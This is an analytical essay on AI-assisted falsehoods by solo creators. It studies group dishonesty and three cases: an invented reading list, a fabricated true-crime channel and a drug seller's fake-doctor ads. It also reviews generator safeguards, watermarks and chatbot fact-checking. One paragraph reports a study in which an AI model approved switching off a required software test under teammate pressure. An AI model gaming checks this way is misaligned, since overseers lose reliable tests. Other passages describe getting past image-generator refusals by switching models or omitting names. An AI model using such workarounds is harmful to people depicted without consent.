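The wider evidence is more encouraging for film crews and newsrooms. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in experiments where people could lie together. Groups lied more when the money was better, when they were in laboratories rather than field studies, and when lying harmed nobody outside the group. Leib has since written that dishonesty spreads from one group member to another, so managers should act on small lies early.

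Colleagues' informal checks probably work better when the crew has met the person a false story would hurt, provided they still feel free to speak. A crew that has sat in a sick girl's kitchen knows whom the story would hurt, while a team writing a case study for a grocery chain may not think of a victim at all.

Some AI models also give way to groups. Wu and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. Three of the other flagship models never agreed, however many teammates asked. A solo creator who sets several AI programs to work together can't assume the extra ones will block a bad decision.

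### Why people keep quiet

People can stop a wrong by refusing to take part or by reporting it, but much of the time they do neither. That happened at Hoyo Films, and even Rolling Stone's fact-checker, who objected, went no further once her editors had decided.

Wu and colleagues, drawing on decades of research on human teams, give two reasons why team members may not object. People often go along with a group even when it is plainly wrong, and they are less likely to act when others could act instead. Dividing the work makes fraud harder, but it also means that a sound recordist who handles one part of a film may never learn enough to know that the whole is false. Each person can also feel that somebody else is responsible.

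When internal objections fail, an insider can still turn to whistleblowing, which usually means disclosing serious wrongdoing to someone outside who could put it right. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 European Union directive that requires organisations to provide channels for such reports and protects people who use them from retaliation. A contractor who edits one video a month for a solo creator might qualify as an insider, but a creator who works entirely alone has no insiders who could report her.

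Could the software report her instead? Slavkovik and colleagues argue that machines should be able to blow the whistle under strict rules, including checking each claim and guarding against false reports. They mainly mean reports about the company that makes the machine, for example when it collects data without consent. They treat reports about the user as a separate matter of confidentiality and want strong protection for privacy at home.

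That caution seems right. A program that reported its users would mistake some novelists for fraudsters, and its maker, who can change how it behaves, would decide what counted as wrongdoing. It would also have trouble detecting that a clip of a tired mother was going out as news. When the program is wrong, refusing to make the clip does less damage than reporting the user.

### What reluctant colleagues were worth

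Suppose a lie needs the help of three people, and each would carry out a fully dishonest instruction 42% of the time, as in the dice game. If they decide independently, all three comply only about 7% of the time. If GPT-4 does all three jobs and complies 93% of the time at each, again independently, it complies at all three about 80% of the time.

Real teams must let the lie through more than 7% of the time, because producers can hire people who have gone along before and colleagues influence each other. If everyone in half of all teams follows whoever decides first, the lie goes through about 25% of the time. Wages and careers would raise the figure further, but it would be lower if the crew had met the victim.

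Colleagues' reluctance therefore probably prevented or softened a good share of outright fabrications. It did much less to stop exaggerations that benefited everyone involved, and nothing to stop mistakes, because people can't refuse to go along with an error they haven't noticed. Leaks came late or not at all, and most of the frauds in ACFE's survey had run for months before anyone caught them.

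A producer needs everyone he asks to agree, but a solo creator can try different AI models until one complies. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, people choosing an assistant by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If a creator tried four models that each refused 75% of the time, and their refusals were independent, at least one would comply about 68% of the time. The refusals would not alert anyone, so nobody else would know she had asked unless the companies running the models checked their records.

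## Three cases in which AI-assisted work reached the public unchecked

The laboratory games about lying involved small sums and no public audience. Reporters have documented real cases in which one or two people used AI to make work containing falsehoods that reached thousands or millions of people uncorrected. Three of these cases are reported in enough detail to follow the work from draft to publication: a newspaper supplement that recommended books nobody had written, a YouTube channel about murders that never happened, and an online drug seller whose advertisements featured doctors who apparently don't exist. The freelancer behind the supplement made a mistake, while the YouTuber invented his stories on purpose. The drug seller's case is harder to judge because he blames other marketers for the doctors.

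### Ten books that nobody wrote

In February 2025 Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, relied on AI to put together a summer guide called "Heat Index" for King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. Two large newspapers printed it three months later. "I should have taken more time," he told one of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

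The Inquirer published the supplement on Thursday 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May. Only five of the 15 titles on its summer reading list were real, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The list credited Percival Everett, who had just won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction, with a novel about a future American West where rain is a luxury. It credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with a thriller about an AI system that secretly influences world events, as 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) reported. Both books were plausible enough for these writers that a reader who wasn't looking for errors could miss them. An article on hammocks cited journal references that nobody could verify, and Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers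 ran summer reading list with book titles made up* also reports quotations from experts whom nobody could identify.

Buscaglia had the first chance to check. Reilly, reporting for CNN, quotes him as saying that he sometimes uses AI for background but always checks the material first. This time he didn't, and no one was there to notice that he had skipped the check.

King Features had the next chance to check the pages. It said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, and that the freelancer had not disclosed his use of it. Without a check of the text, such a policy works only if freelancers obey it or admit breaking it, and those who break it have a reason to keep quiet. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether an editor there read the pages. Its chief executive declined to comment and a spokeswoman declined to answer written questions about the policy, according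 to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

Any editor who read the list can't have looked up many of the books. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, so anyone who looked up two at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding an invented one, and anyone who looked up three would have had a 98% chance. Three months passed between Buscaglia's draft and the printing, so there was no great hurry.

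The Sun-Times's circulation department made the deal with King Features to save money. Melissa Bell, who runs the paper's nonprofit owner, Chicago Public Media, later listed her own quick approval of the deal as one of five human mistakes that led to the mess. Victor Lim, a vice president, told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that nobody at the company had reviewed the section and that it had not usually reviewed such inserts. Because another publisher produced them, he said, the company had "falsely made the assumption" that somebody at that publisher would edit them. The Inquirer's newsroom did not help edit or produce the supplement either.

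Finally, subscribers reasonably assumed that the newspaper's staff had produced the reading list. The list had no byline, and Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the Sun-Times had put its own name on the cover with no sign that it had bought the contents.

So everyone had some reason to think that someone else had checked. Rolling Stone's managing editor made a similar mistake, but his magazine had a fact-checker, who raised an objection. The review that the newspapers were relying on for "Heat Index" may never have happened. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, doesn't really blame the newspapers' editors, since a respected media company had produced the section, and argues that King Features should have edited it thoroughly. That seems right about King Features, but generous to the newspapers, which put their names on pages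 that none of their editors had read.

The Sun-Times was already printing bought-in sections unread, so AI did not remove the review, but it made the lack of review more harmful. A tired freelancer working from memory might get a date or a publisher wrong, but he would be unlikely to invent ten novels by accident. Money also played a part. Two months earlier, the Sun-Times had announced that 20% of its staff had accepted buyouts. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes Bell's apology, in which she wrote that the supplement ran instead of the summer entertainment coverage that the paper's own staff had published for years. One person's work with AI had replaced a team's work, and the paper also lost the team's checks.

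On the evening of Monday 19 May, a book blogger called Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list on Instagram and pointed out that many titles were fake, which the newspaper had missed. One of her followers posted the list on the social network Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning. At 8:44 an executive emailed Bell, who thought the picture was itself an AI-generated joke. 404 Media published its story two hours later.

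The Sun-Times then removed the section from its electronic edition and told subscribers it would not charge them for it, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*. It promised to label licensed material, and a new standards team is to review all the material it buys with newsroom editors. The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, said the paper was investigating and did not yet know the extent of the false material, according to *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025). The Inquirer's editor said it was looking at ways to vet supplements better. King Features said it would stop working with Buscaglia, but that does not prevent another freelancer from using AI without disclosing it.

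### Murders that never happened

Several people could have checked "Heat Index" before it was published. Only one person worked on the YouTube channel True Crime Case Files, and he knew that everything on it was false. Larson, the reporter who interviewed him, calls him John, and 404 Media used the pseudonym Paul. During the pandemic he and his family watched hours of *Dateline*, NBC's crime programme, and he taught himself its formula of a scandalous affair, a brutal crime and a stunning trial.

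His first AI videos were parodies of Hallmark's romantic films, and he labelled them as AI. The most popular got perhaps 20 views, he told Larson (2025) in *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?*, a report broadcast on American public radio. Around Thanksgiving 2023 he turned to crime stories and stopped labelling his videos as AI. ChatGPT wrote about half of each script and he wrote the rest, according to Futurism, and an image generator made the pictures. He uploaded more than 150 videos in all, two or three of them in some weeks. He gained about 100,000 subscribers and earned enough to live on.

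John concluded that people won't watch videos labelled as AI. His experience is weak evidence for that, because he changed the subject along with the label, and a lurid murder would probably have drawn more viewers than a parody of a Christmas film anyway. But he believed it, so he expected to lose his income if he disclosed that his videos were AI.

His best-known video was a 26-minute story about an estate agent in Littleton, Colorado, whose affair with his stepson ended in murder. Nearly two million people watched it. In August 2024 some of them wrote to The Denver Post to ask why the paper had never covered the case, according to 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*. Elizabeth Hernandez, a reporter there, had worked at the paper in 2014, around the time of the supposed murder, and thought she would have remembered it. She called several law enforcement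 officials, who confirmed that no such crime had happened. By then the channel had been running for eight months, according to The Star's *A 'true crime' video about a man’s 'secret affair'* (2024).

Her few phone calls were the check a television company would have made before filming. Any producer making a documentary about the case would have looked for the court file, the family and the detective, and found none of them. John never needed them, because the software could produce the houses, the faces and the narrator without anyone going to Littleton. The pictures didn't look much like the place, but only people who knew the area noticed.

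John told Larson that he had no misgivings. He argued that true crime turns real people's suffering into entertainment, and that his videos offered the same luridness without hurting anyone, like a "vegan alternative". He has a point about the genre. Charlie Shunick, whose sister Mickey was abducted and murdered in 2012, estimates that people have made thousands of videos, documentaries and podcasts about the death. She agrees that real true crime can hurt survivors again, but she thinks John is no better as long as he pretends his cases are true. She says families of missing people struggle to get a reporter or a police officer to answer an email, and invented cases use up some of that attention. John's argument also doesn't justify presenting the cases as real, since it applies equally to videos labelled as fiction.

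About six months after the Denver Post's report, Larson asked YouTube for comment on the videos. A few days later the company told him it had deleted the channel for breaking its rules against child sexual exploitation, not because John had used AI or lied about the stories being true. John disputes this and says all his characters were over 18. Tubefilter (2025) linked the deletion to the Littleton video and described it as an example of a no-go zone for creators using generative AI, but YouTube's own explanation to Larson is better evidence of why it deleted the channel.

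John went on to publish his stories as podcasts, and other YouTube channels with similar names were already turning out more invented cases.

Later channels made the trick harder to detect. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described a network of channels that summarise real news about the war in Ukraine, unrest in Iran and American foreign policy, and mix in invented events. Artificial newsreaders present both in the same style. The only hint of AI is the label that YouTube automatically adds to machine-dubbed translations. A viewer who looked up one of the real stories would find it confirmed, and might then trust the false one beside it. The Littleton story was easier to check, because a single search would have turned up no coverage.

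### A drug seller with two employees

Medvi sells weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs online. Its only full-time employees are its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother Elliot, though it also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, according to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026). Gallagher told The New York Times that he built the company with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. Medvi took in $401 million in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (EMARKETER, 2026).

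Medvi is a middleman. Two other firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. It is unclear whether that compliance work covers Medvi's advertising. The weight-loss drugs are compounded versions of the medicines sold as Wegovy and Zepbound, meaning that a pharmacy prepares them itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before they are sold, so honest marketing matters more than usual.

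In May 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Medvi's website showed before-and-after photographs of patients who did not exist. They were weight-loss pictures that had circulated online for years, with the faces swapped using AI. The site also displayed the logos of newspapers and magazines that had not written about the company, and listed a practitioner, Tzvi Doron, who told Futurism he had nothing to do with Medvi. Gallagher has since acknowledged that his first site used AI-generated photographs and swapped faces. The New York Times wrote that Medvi had stopped using them, but Dupré (2026) says in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that this was not true.

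A routine clearance check would have stopped those pictures, because a producer asking for the patients' signed releases would have learned that the patients did not exist.

Medvi's advertisements had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 3 April 2026 Buntz searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active Medvi ads. Many ran under the names of doctors who appear to be invented, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore" and a "Dr. Robert Whitworth" whose Montana address does not seem to exist. Several of these supposed doctors recited the same script. Business Insider traced another, "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD", to a page with an Angolan telephone number that had once belonged to a gospel musician.

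Two people could not have reviewed all this by the old methods. A clearance editor at an American network used to handle 200 items a week, and at that rate 5,000 advertisements would have taken one editor 25 weeks. Many of Medvi's advertisements were near copies of one another, which would have shortened the job. Even a quick review would have given an editor reason to question Professor Dongledore.

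On 20 February 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". The agency objected that the website medvi.io suggested Medvi had compounded the drugs itself, and that the line "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied the FDA had approved or evaluated the product. It warned that it could seek an injunction or seize goods if Medvi didn't correct the violations, and that its list of violations might not be complete.

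In the passages that Buntz quotes and describes, the FDA addressed wording that a layman might think harmless, and might even defend as accurate. It didn't mention the invented doctors or the swapped faces. A specialist lawyer would have been much more likely to see the problem with the wording, so this is a good example of an error that a solo creator can't catch by being honest and careful.

The founder replied on 8 April in a statement about "external speculation". He said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate, a marketer who earns a commission for sending customers to Medvi, and that the letter concerned this affiliate's outdated text. He said that Medvi's own address was medvi.org and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". Medvi had told the affiliate to remove the material. The company also said that it had only recently become aware of advertisements with doctors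 who might be AI-generated, and that it now clearly prohibited them.

The reply may be accurate about who ran medvi.io when the FDA looked at it. Medvi does have affiliates, and Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising went through them. But the letter also used a Medvi email address. When Futurism first wrote about medvi.io, the site had no notice about affiliates and gave the same contact address as medvi.org. And in December 2025, when the FDA says medvi.io was in breach, medvi.org's homepage showed the same AI-generated bottles, labelled with Medvi's name, that the agency called misleading. Dupré found from archived copies that the bottles disappeared after the warning. Medvi did not answer when she asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site.

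The explanation for the doctors is harder to accept. Gallagher told Business Insider that the company had "a clear policy" of either disclosing any actor or AI playing a doctor or not using them. The small print on Medvi's website warned that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", so whoever wrote it had thought about AI doctors and chosen a disclaimer over a ban. After Business Insider raised the matter, the number of active advertisements fell by about 44%, from more than 5,000 to about 2,800. That is more than the 30% supposedly run by affiliates, though Gallagher may have meant 30% of the spending, and some advertisements may have ended for other reasons.

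Medvi relied on its affiliates to follow its policy, but they earned money from whatever sold. Its partners handled some compliance. Patients who saw a doctor's face could reasonably assume that somebody had checked his licence. The New York Times examined the company's accounts to verify its revenue, but its profile of 2 April mentioned neither the FDA's letter nor the invented doctors. The letter was six weeks old by then, and the FDA keeps a public database of such letters, in which Close Concerns found dozens to telehealth companies.

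Medvi also faces legal claims that no court had decided when Buntz wrote. One class action, filed in California on 20 March 2026, alleges that the company benefits from spam sent by affiliates. It puts damages at $1,000 an email and the number of people affected at 100,000 or more, which would come to at least $100 million if the court accepted both figures. Another suit accuses OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx, one of which Medvi relied on for compliance, of selling tirzepatide tablets with no demonstrated way of being absorbed. Medvi is not a defendant in that suit, but the plaintiff says he or she bought the tablets through it. Nancy Glick, a campaigner at the National Consumers League, says that Medvi is breaking federal advertising law, according to Moneywise.

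On 10 April Medvi removed two named doctors from its website after Buntz asked them for comment. It still seems to use affiliates. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a paid promotion dated 29 June, recommends the company's erectile dysfunction drug, which "Dr. Whitworth" had also advertised. The promotion includes affiliate links, and its writer discloses that a sale may earn a commission.

### Which missing check would have mattered

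People often describe cases like these as failures to check AI's output, but that fits only "Heat Index" well. John had nothing to learn from a fact-checker, and Medvi's problem was partly that the people making the advertisements gained from them. A check had to come with different powers in each case:

| Case | Layer most likely to have stopped it | What that layer needed | Who exposed it instead |
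|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat Index" | A copy editor or fact-checker | A few minutes with a library catalogue | A book blogger and her followers |
| True Crime Case Files | A broadcaster or other buyer | The power to refuse a video or insist on a label | Viewers who wrote to The Denver Post, and its reporter |
| Medvi's advertisements | A clearance editor outside the company | The power to hold an advertisement until the doctor proved to be real | Reporters at several publications |

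The first row is the safest guess because Buscaglia wanted the list to be right and would presumably have fixed it if anybody had told him about the errors. Even a friend with no authority could have prevented the mistake, and an AI reviewer with access to a library catalogue might have too.

A friend could have told John to label his videos, but he had already tried labels and thought they drove viewers away. A human narrator and a camera crew might have been a slightly stronger informal check. Some of these people might have refused once they learned that he meant to present the story as true, though others would probably have treated it as fiction and taken the fee. Only someone who controlled the release and didn't depend on the channel's income could have insisted on labels.

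More staff would have been least certain to help at Medvi. A compliance employee could have asked for each doctor's licence number, but Gallagher, as the owner, could have overruled her. Other sellers with more staff broke the same rules. The networks' old clearance editors were better placed because they worked for the company that ran the advertisement and could refuse it. In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta about AI-made pictures and spokespeople in weight-loss advertisements, in a letter that cited Meta's own policies on drug advertising (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025).

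The makers' intentions also affected what happened once somebody found the problem. Buscaglia admitted the mistake the same day and told NPR it was "on me 100 percent", and the newspapers could withdraw the list and change their rules. John moved to podcasts. Medvi removed some material as reporters found it, but Dupré could still open a page on its website showing a bottle labelled "take one table by mouth twice daily". Detective controls work well when the maker wants to be corrected, but otherwise whoever detects the problem has to keep looking.

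### Why three scandals give no failure rate

All three cases are public knowledge because reporters wrote about them. Researchers who collect incidents also depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has an entry on True Crime Case Files that reproduces a press article about the channel. An invented murder that no reporter investigates is therefore likely to be missing from the database too.

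The cases can't show how often checks inside a company succeed, because successes leave no public trace, and this makes it look as if outsiders catch every error. If in February an editor at King Features had looked up the novel attributed to Percival Everett, there would have been no scandal to record. The cases also can't show how many falsehoods everyone misses. Even people who find errors in newspaper stories about themselves seldom tell the paper.

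The errors that become known are also unusual. A list of imaginary novels by famous authors is funny, and anyone can check it in a minute. The Littleton video had nearly two million viewers and named a real town with a newspaper nearby. John's channel had more than 150 other videos that were just as false, but this one brought the flood of tips. An exaggerated claim about a vitamin, seen by 400 people, would probably attract no reporter.

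Counts of incidents also depend on how hard people look for them. The FDA announced 30 warning letters to telehealth companies in March 2026, and said it had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertising in six months, more than in the preceding decade. Advertisers can hardly have become that much more dishonest so quickly, and the agency had launched a crackdown the previous September. It sent 25 more letters to telehealth sellers in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

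Those letters also weaken the link between Medvi's tiny staff and its violations. FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026) has the same date as Medvi's letter and followed a similar review of that company's website. The main violations across the batch of 30 were the same two that the agency found at medvi.io. Some of the thousands of other letters went to pharmaceutical companies, which have lawyers and review committees. So the wording about active ingredients may reflect how this market sells drugs more than the effects of running a company with two people and some software. The swapped faces are better evidence about AI, since Gallagher admitted using it to make pictures of patients.

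Similar doubts apply to the newspapers. In 2023 Sports Illustrated cut ties with a company that had supplied it with articles under the names of writers who did not exist, so "Heat Index" was not the first case of a publisher trusting a supplier too much. In all three cases, we can only guess what would have happened without AI. Buscaglia might have written a dull but accurate list, or copied one from elsewhere.

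Finding out whether solo creators using AI publish more falsehoods than teams do would require checking random samples of both in the same way. For true-crime videos, that would mean looking up every sampled case in court records, including those nobody has complained about. DFRLab looked at a whole network of channels rather than one notorious video, but those channels were already misleading viewers, so its figures can't show how often solo creators using AI publish falsehoods either.

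## Checks built into AI tools

None of the AI tools used to make the summer reading list, the Littleton murder story or Medvi's patients stopped the work. But the companies that run such tools see what a solo creator is making before anyone else does, and they can refuse to generate it, which blocks at least that one clip. The creator can also ask an AI reviewer to find problems in her finished script, but she is free to ignore its feedback.

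### From request to picture

Suppose the solo creator of the lake video asks ChatGPT for a picture of the water company's chief executive emptying a bucket of sewage into the lake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. A language model refuses the request if it breaks OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the request together with any photo she uploaded. That model also checks the finished picture before she sees it.

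OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. One version of the generator showed a forbidden image for 1.09% of the prompts and the other for 1.41%. These figures make the checks look more effective than they are, because more than three-quarters of the prompts produced a harmless picture anyway. In the better version, the checks blocked 21.9% of prompts. If all of those prompts would have produced forbidden images, the checks stopped about 95% of the forbidden images. The same calculation gives only 78% for the category that OpenAI calls wrongdoing.

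Video generators use similar checks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scanned prompts, video frames and audio transcripts in Sora, a video generator it withdrew in April 2026. In OpenAI's tests, the checks caught between 95% and nearly 100% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. But in *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims and got videos for 16, most of them realistic enough to pass for news.

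Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured whether its filters caught forbidden material such as nudity, gore and extremism, and a calm news clip about something that never happened may contain none of it. The system card acknowledges that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers" (programs that sort material into categories).

Companies also differ widely in what they refuse. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts for celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Most of the team works for Sony, which owns many fictional characters. Stability AI's private models refused about 1% of the prompts, and one of Amazon's refused about 50%. The three models that anyone can download refused none.

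Refusals also depended on wording. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a character. When prompts described the person or character without the name, the 14 models refused only 7–8% of them on average, and 27–28% of them produced something recognisable. These rates are rough, because the program that judged the pictures was right only about two-thirds of the time on its own test images. Still, a solo creator who is refused by one company's model can evidently try another company's or leave out the name.

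### Whose face is it?

AI video generators can check consent best when the person depicted gives it directly. Google lets subscribers make a personal avatar, a digital double that speaks whatever they type. According to Luk's *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (2026), users upload a selfie and a voice recording, and Google ties the avatar to their account and restricts it to their own likeness. Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) adds that users first go through a verification process. YouTube's help pages state that YouTube may use such recordings, with help from human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission.

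This works because the user and the subject are the same person, so it doesn't help a creator who wants to show somebody else. Sora at first blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. Later, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos but took the user's word about consent, whereas a producer would have asked for it in writing.

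Google's video model can change what a person in existing footage appears to say, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the company is restricting this ability until it understands how to offer it safely. The ability would matter a great deal to journalism because it would let an editor deliberately turn a denial into an admission with a one-sentence prompt. The editor of the lake video did this by accident with an ordinary cut.

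People who find their face in another user's Gemini picture can complain to Google if they are adults, have a personal Google account and live where Google's selfie verification is available. This check can catch a problem only after the picture has been made, and it depends on the person seeing the picture.

### Marks that travel with a file

Generators also mark what they make. OpenAI attaches metadata to its images under a standard called C2PA, which records where a file came from and how it changed, and protects the record with a cryptographic signature. Taking a screenshot can remove the metadata, so OpenAI now also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google that is part of the image itself. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, the audio company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao plan to adopt SynthID too. The article also reports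 that the European Union's AI Act would require providers to mark AI content from August 2026, with penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue.

Marks that identify AI-made content help only if someone can read them. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detection tools from 13 companies. It found tools from six and fooled all but one of them. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) cites research showing that a picture's metadata can be valid and still omit that AI made it, even when the pixels carry a watermark.

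For a solo creator, the metadata could serve as part of the log that COSO recommends, since she can't easily rewrite a signed record. But it covers only how she made the file, so a genuine film of brown water from a different lake would still carry an accurate record.

### What a generator cannot know

A generator rarely has information about whether the scene it draws ever happened. The creator may want brown water for a documentary, a drama or a joke. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that providers scrutinise requests for things that people accept as proof, such as identity cards, company notices, clinical scans and pictures of a crisis. That might stop a forged laboratory report about the lake, but it would do little to stop an invented scene of the lake itself.

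Generators also can't check contracts signed elsewhere. *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post by Xerost on Google's developer forum, describes a company with a signed licence to make AI videos of an artist. Google's filter rejected the artist's photograph before generation began, and the only reply shown told the developer to ask a sales representative or try another forum. The filter had no way to check the licence, which a network's lawyer would have asked to see, and readers of the post can't verify it either.

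The hardest case is a film whose parts are all harmless. The creator might generate clips of a man in overalls turning a valve, brown water, and a girl asleep in a hospital bed, then use another program to record a narration naming the water company. Each clip would pass any filter, but the finished film accuses the company of poisoning a child. No single tool processed the whole film, so only someone reviewing the finished cut could have objected, which used to be the standards reviewer's job. A service that generates the pictures, adds the voice and edits the film could in principle review all of it, but it would still have to work out whether the accusation was true.

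### The review-writing tool and the pencil

Even if tools can't know these things, a regulator might hold their owners responsible for foreseeable lies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, tried this with Rytr, a writing service that offered to generate customer reviews. The FTC's September 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and so would almost certainly be false. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering review-writing. The order became final in December 2024, with two commissioners dissenting.

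Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the order against Rytr, later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the commission cancelled it with Rytr's agreement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains when the law lets the commission act against a company for giving others the means to deceive. The company must supply misleading marketing material, sell something inherently deceptive, or know (or have reason to know) that its customer will use its product to break the law. The commission found that the complaint showed none of these. The tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, paper or printers.

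The pencil comparison fails in one respect, because a pencil doesn't add details the writer never thought of. The commission's argument about the missing evidence was stronger, since nobody had produced a false review that reached the public. The commission also left itself room to act against a toolmaker that knows what a customer is doing.

For now, whoever publishes bears most of the responsibility. The law firm Fox Rothschild read the FTC's decision that way in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), and noted that the commission had also written to companies about its rule against fake reviews. A solo creator in the United States is therefore responsible for details that her software invented, and the software's maker has less legal reason to prevent them.

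### An AI reviewer reads the lake script

Since generators leave so much unchecked, a careful solo creator might ask a chatbot to review her script. Suppose the script reads: "Northmere Water pumped sewage into the lake last July. Ella, fourteen, swam there and was ill for a week. 'They knew all along,' says Tom Birch, who speaks for the residents."

She should ask the reviewer to list every claim before it judges any of them. The script states that the company pumped the sewage, that this happened in July, that Ella is fourteen, that she swam in the lake, that she was ill for a week and that the company knew. By putting the two sentences side by side, it also implies that the sewage made her ill. The reviewer has to list that claim too, because viewers will infer it.

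Next, the reviewer compares each claim with a document. The laboratory's report shows sewage in the water but doesn't show who put it there or what made Ella ill. An AI reviewer can detect these gaps if the creator uploads the report itself, not a chatbot's summary.

The third job is to list the people and rights involved, with a question about the paperwork for each. The list would include Ella and her parent, Mr Birch, the music, the narrator's voice and any company logo in the pictures. The reviewer can point out that a signed release is missing, but it can't detect that Ella's mother hesitated before signing.

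There are also legal risks. "They knew all along" accuses a named company of deliberate misconduct, and attributing the words to Mr Birch gives little protection. He is also suing the company, but the reviewer will learn this only if the creator mentions it or the case appears online.

Finally, the reviewer should send the hard questions to a person. Here a lawyer should read the accusation, and somebody other than the creator should consider whether a fourteen-year-old's illness belongs in the film. A safer script might read: "Tests found sewage in the lake last July. Ella, fourteen, swam there and was ill that week, but the tests don't show why. The residents are suing Northmere Water." The script would also need the company's reply.

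### How good are chatbots at checking facts?

How well chatbots catch false claims depends heavily on the claims. In January 2026 NewsGuard put ten false news claims to 11 leading chatbots. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, close to the 30% miss rate in the earlier illustration of three reviewers. Later in the year NewsGuard and NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots handled these surprisingly well, though the AI summaries above some search results needed more caution.

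The chatbots may have improved between the two tests, or the second set of questions may have been easier, because state propaganda attracts a lot of human fact-checkers. Tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, lend some support to the second explanation. The false stories it tested included a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a Green Party video with a false caption. Every model that had got these two wrong answered correctly after Full Fact published its fact-checks. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested its models through a programming interface (API) and not through the ordinary ChatGPT.

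So a chatbot partly looks up what human checkers have already established, which helps with a famous hoax. But nobody has published a fact-check about Ella and the lake, so the reviewer would have only the creator's documents to check against.

Chatbots are much worse at recognising fake footage. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that three leading chatbots, shown Sora videos without the watermark, failed to recognise them as AI-made in 78% to 95% of prompts. One of the three was ChatGPT, which is made by OpenAI, the company behind Sora. If a stranger sends the creator a generated clip of dead fish, she can't count on a chatbot to notice that it's fake.

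### Checking whether a licence covers a face

In November 2026, Yan Ren of Singapore Management University tested five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) on one part of legal review, deciding whether a company may use a particular person's face. The test used Ren's own face. Ren gave the chatbots a picture, a request from an invented company and a licence record. A stated policy allowed the use only if the person's valid permission covered that purpose at that time.

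The chatbots followed this rule almost perfectly. In the main experiments on permission, they approved none of the 540 requests that lacked valid authorisation, including ones where Ren had withdrawn permission, granted it for another purpose or supposedly agreed by word of mouth. They approved all 60 valid requests in the largest set of tests. Across the whole study, they wrongly held up two of 174 valid requests.

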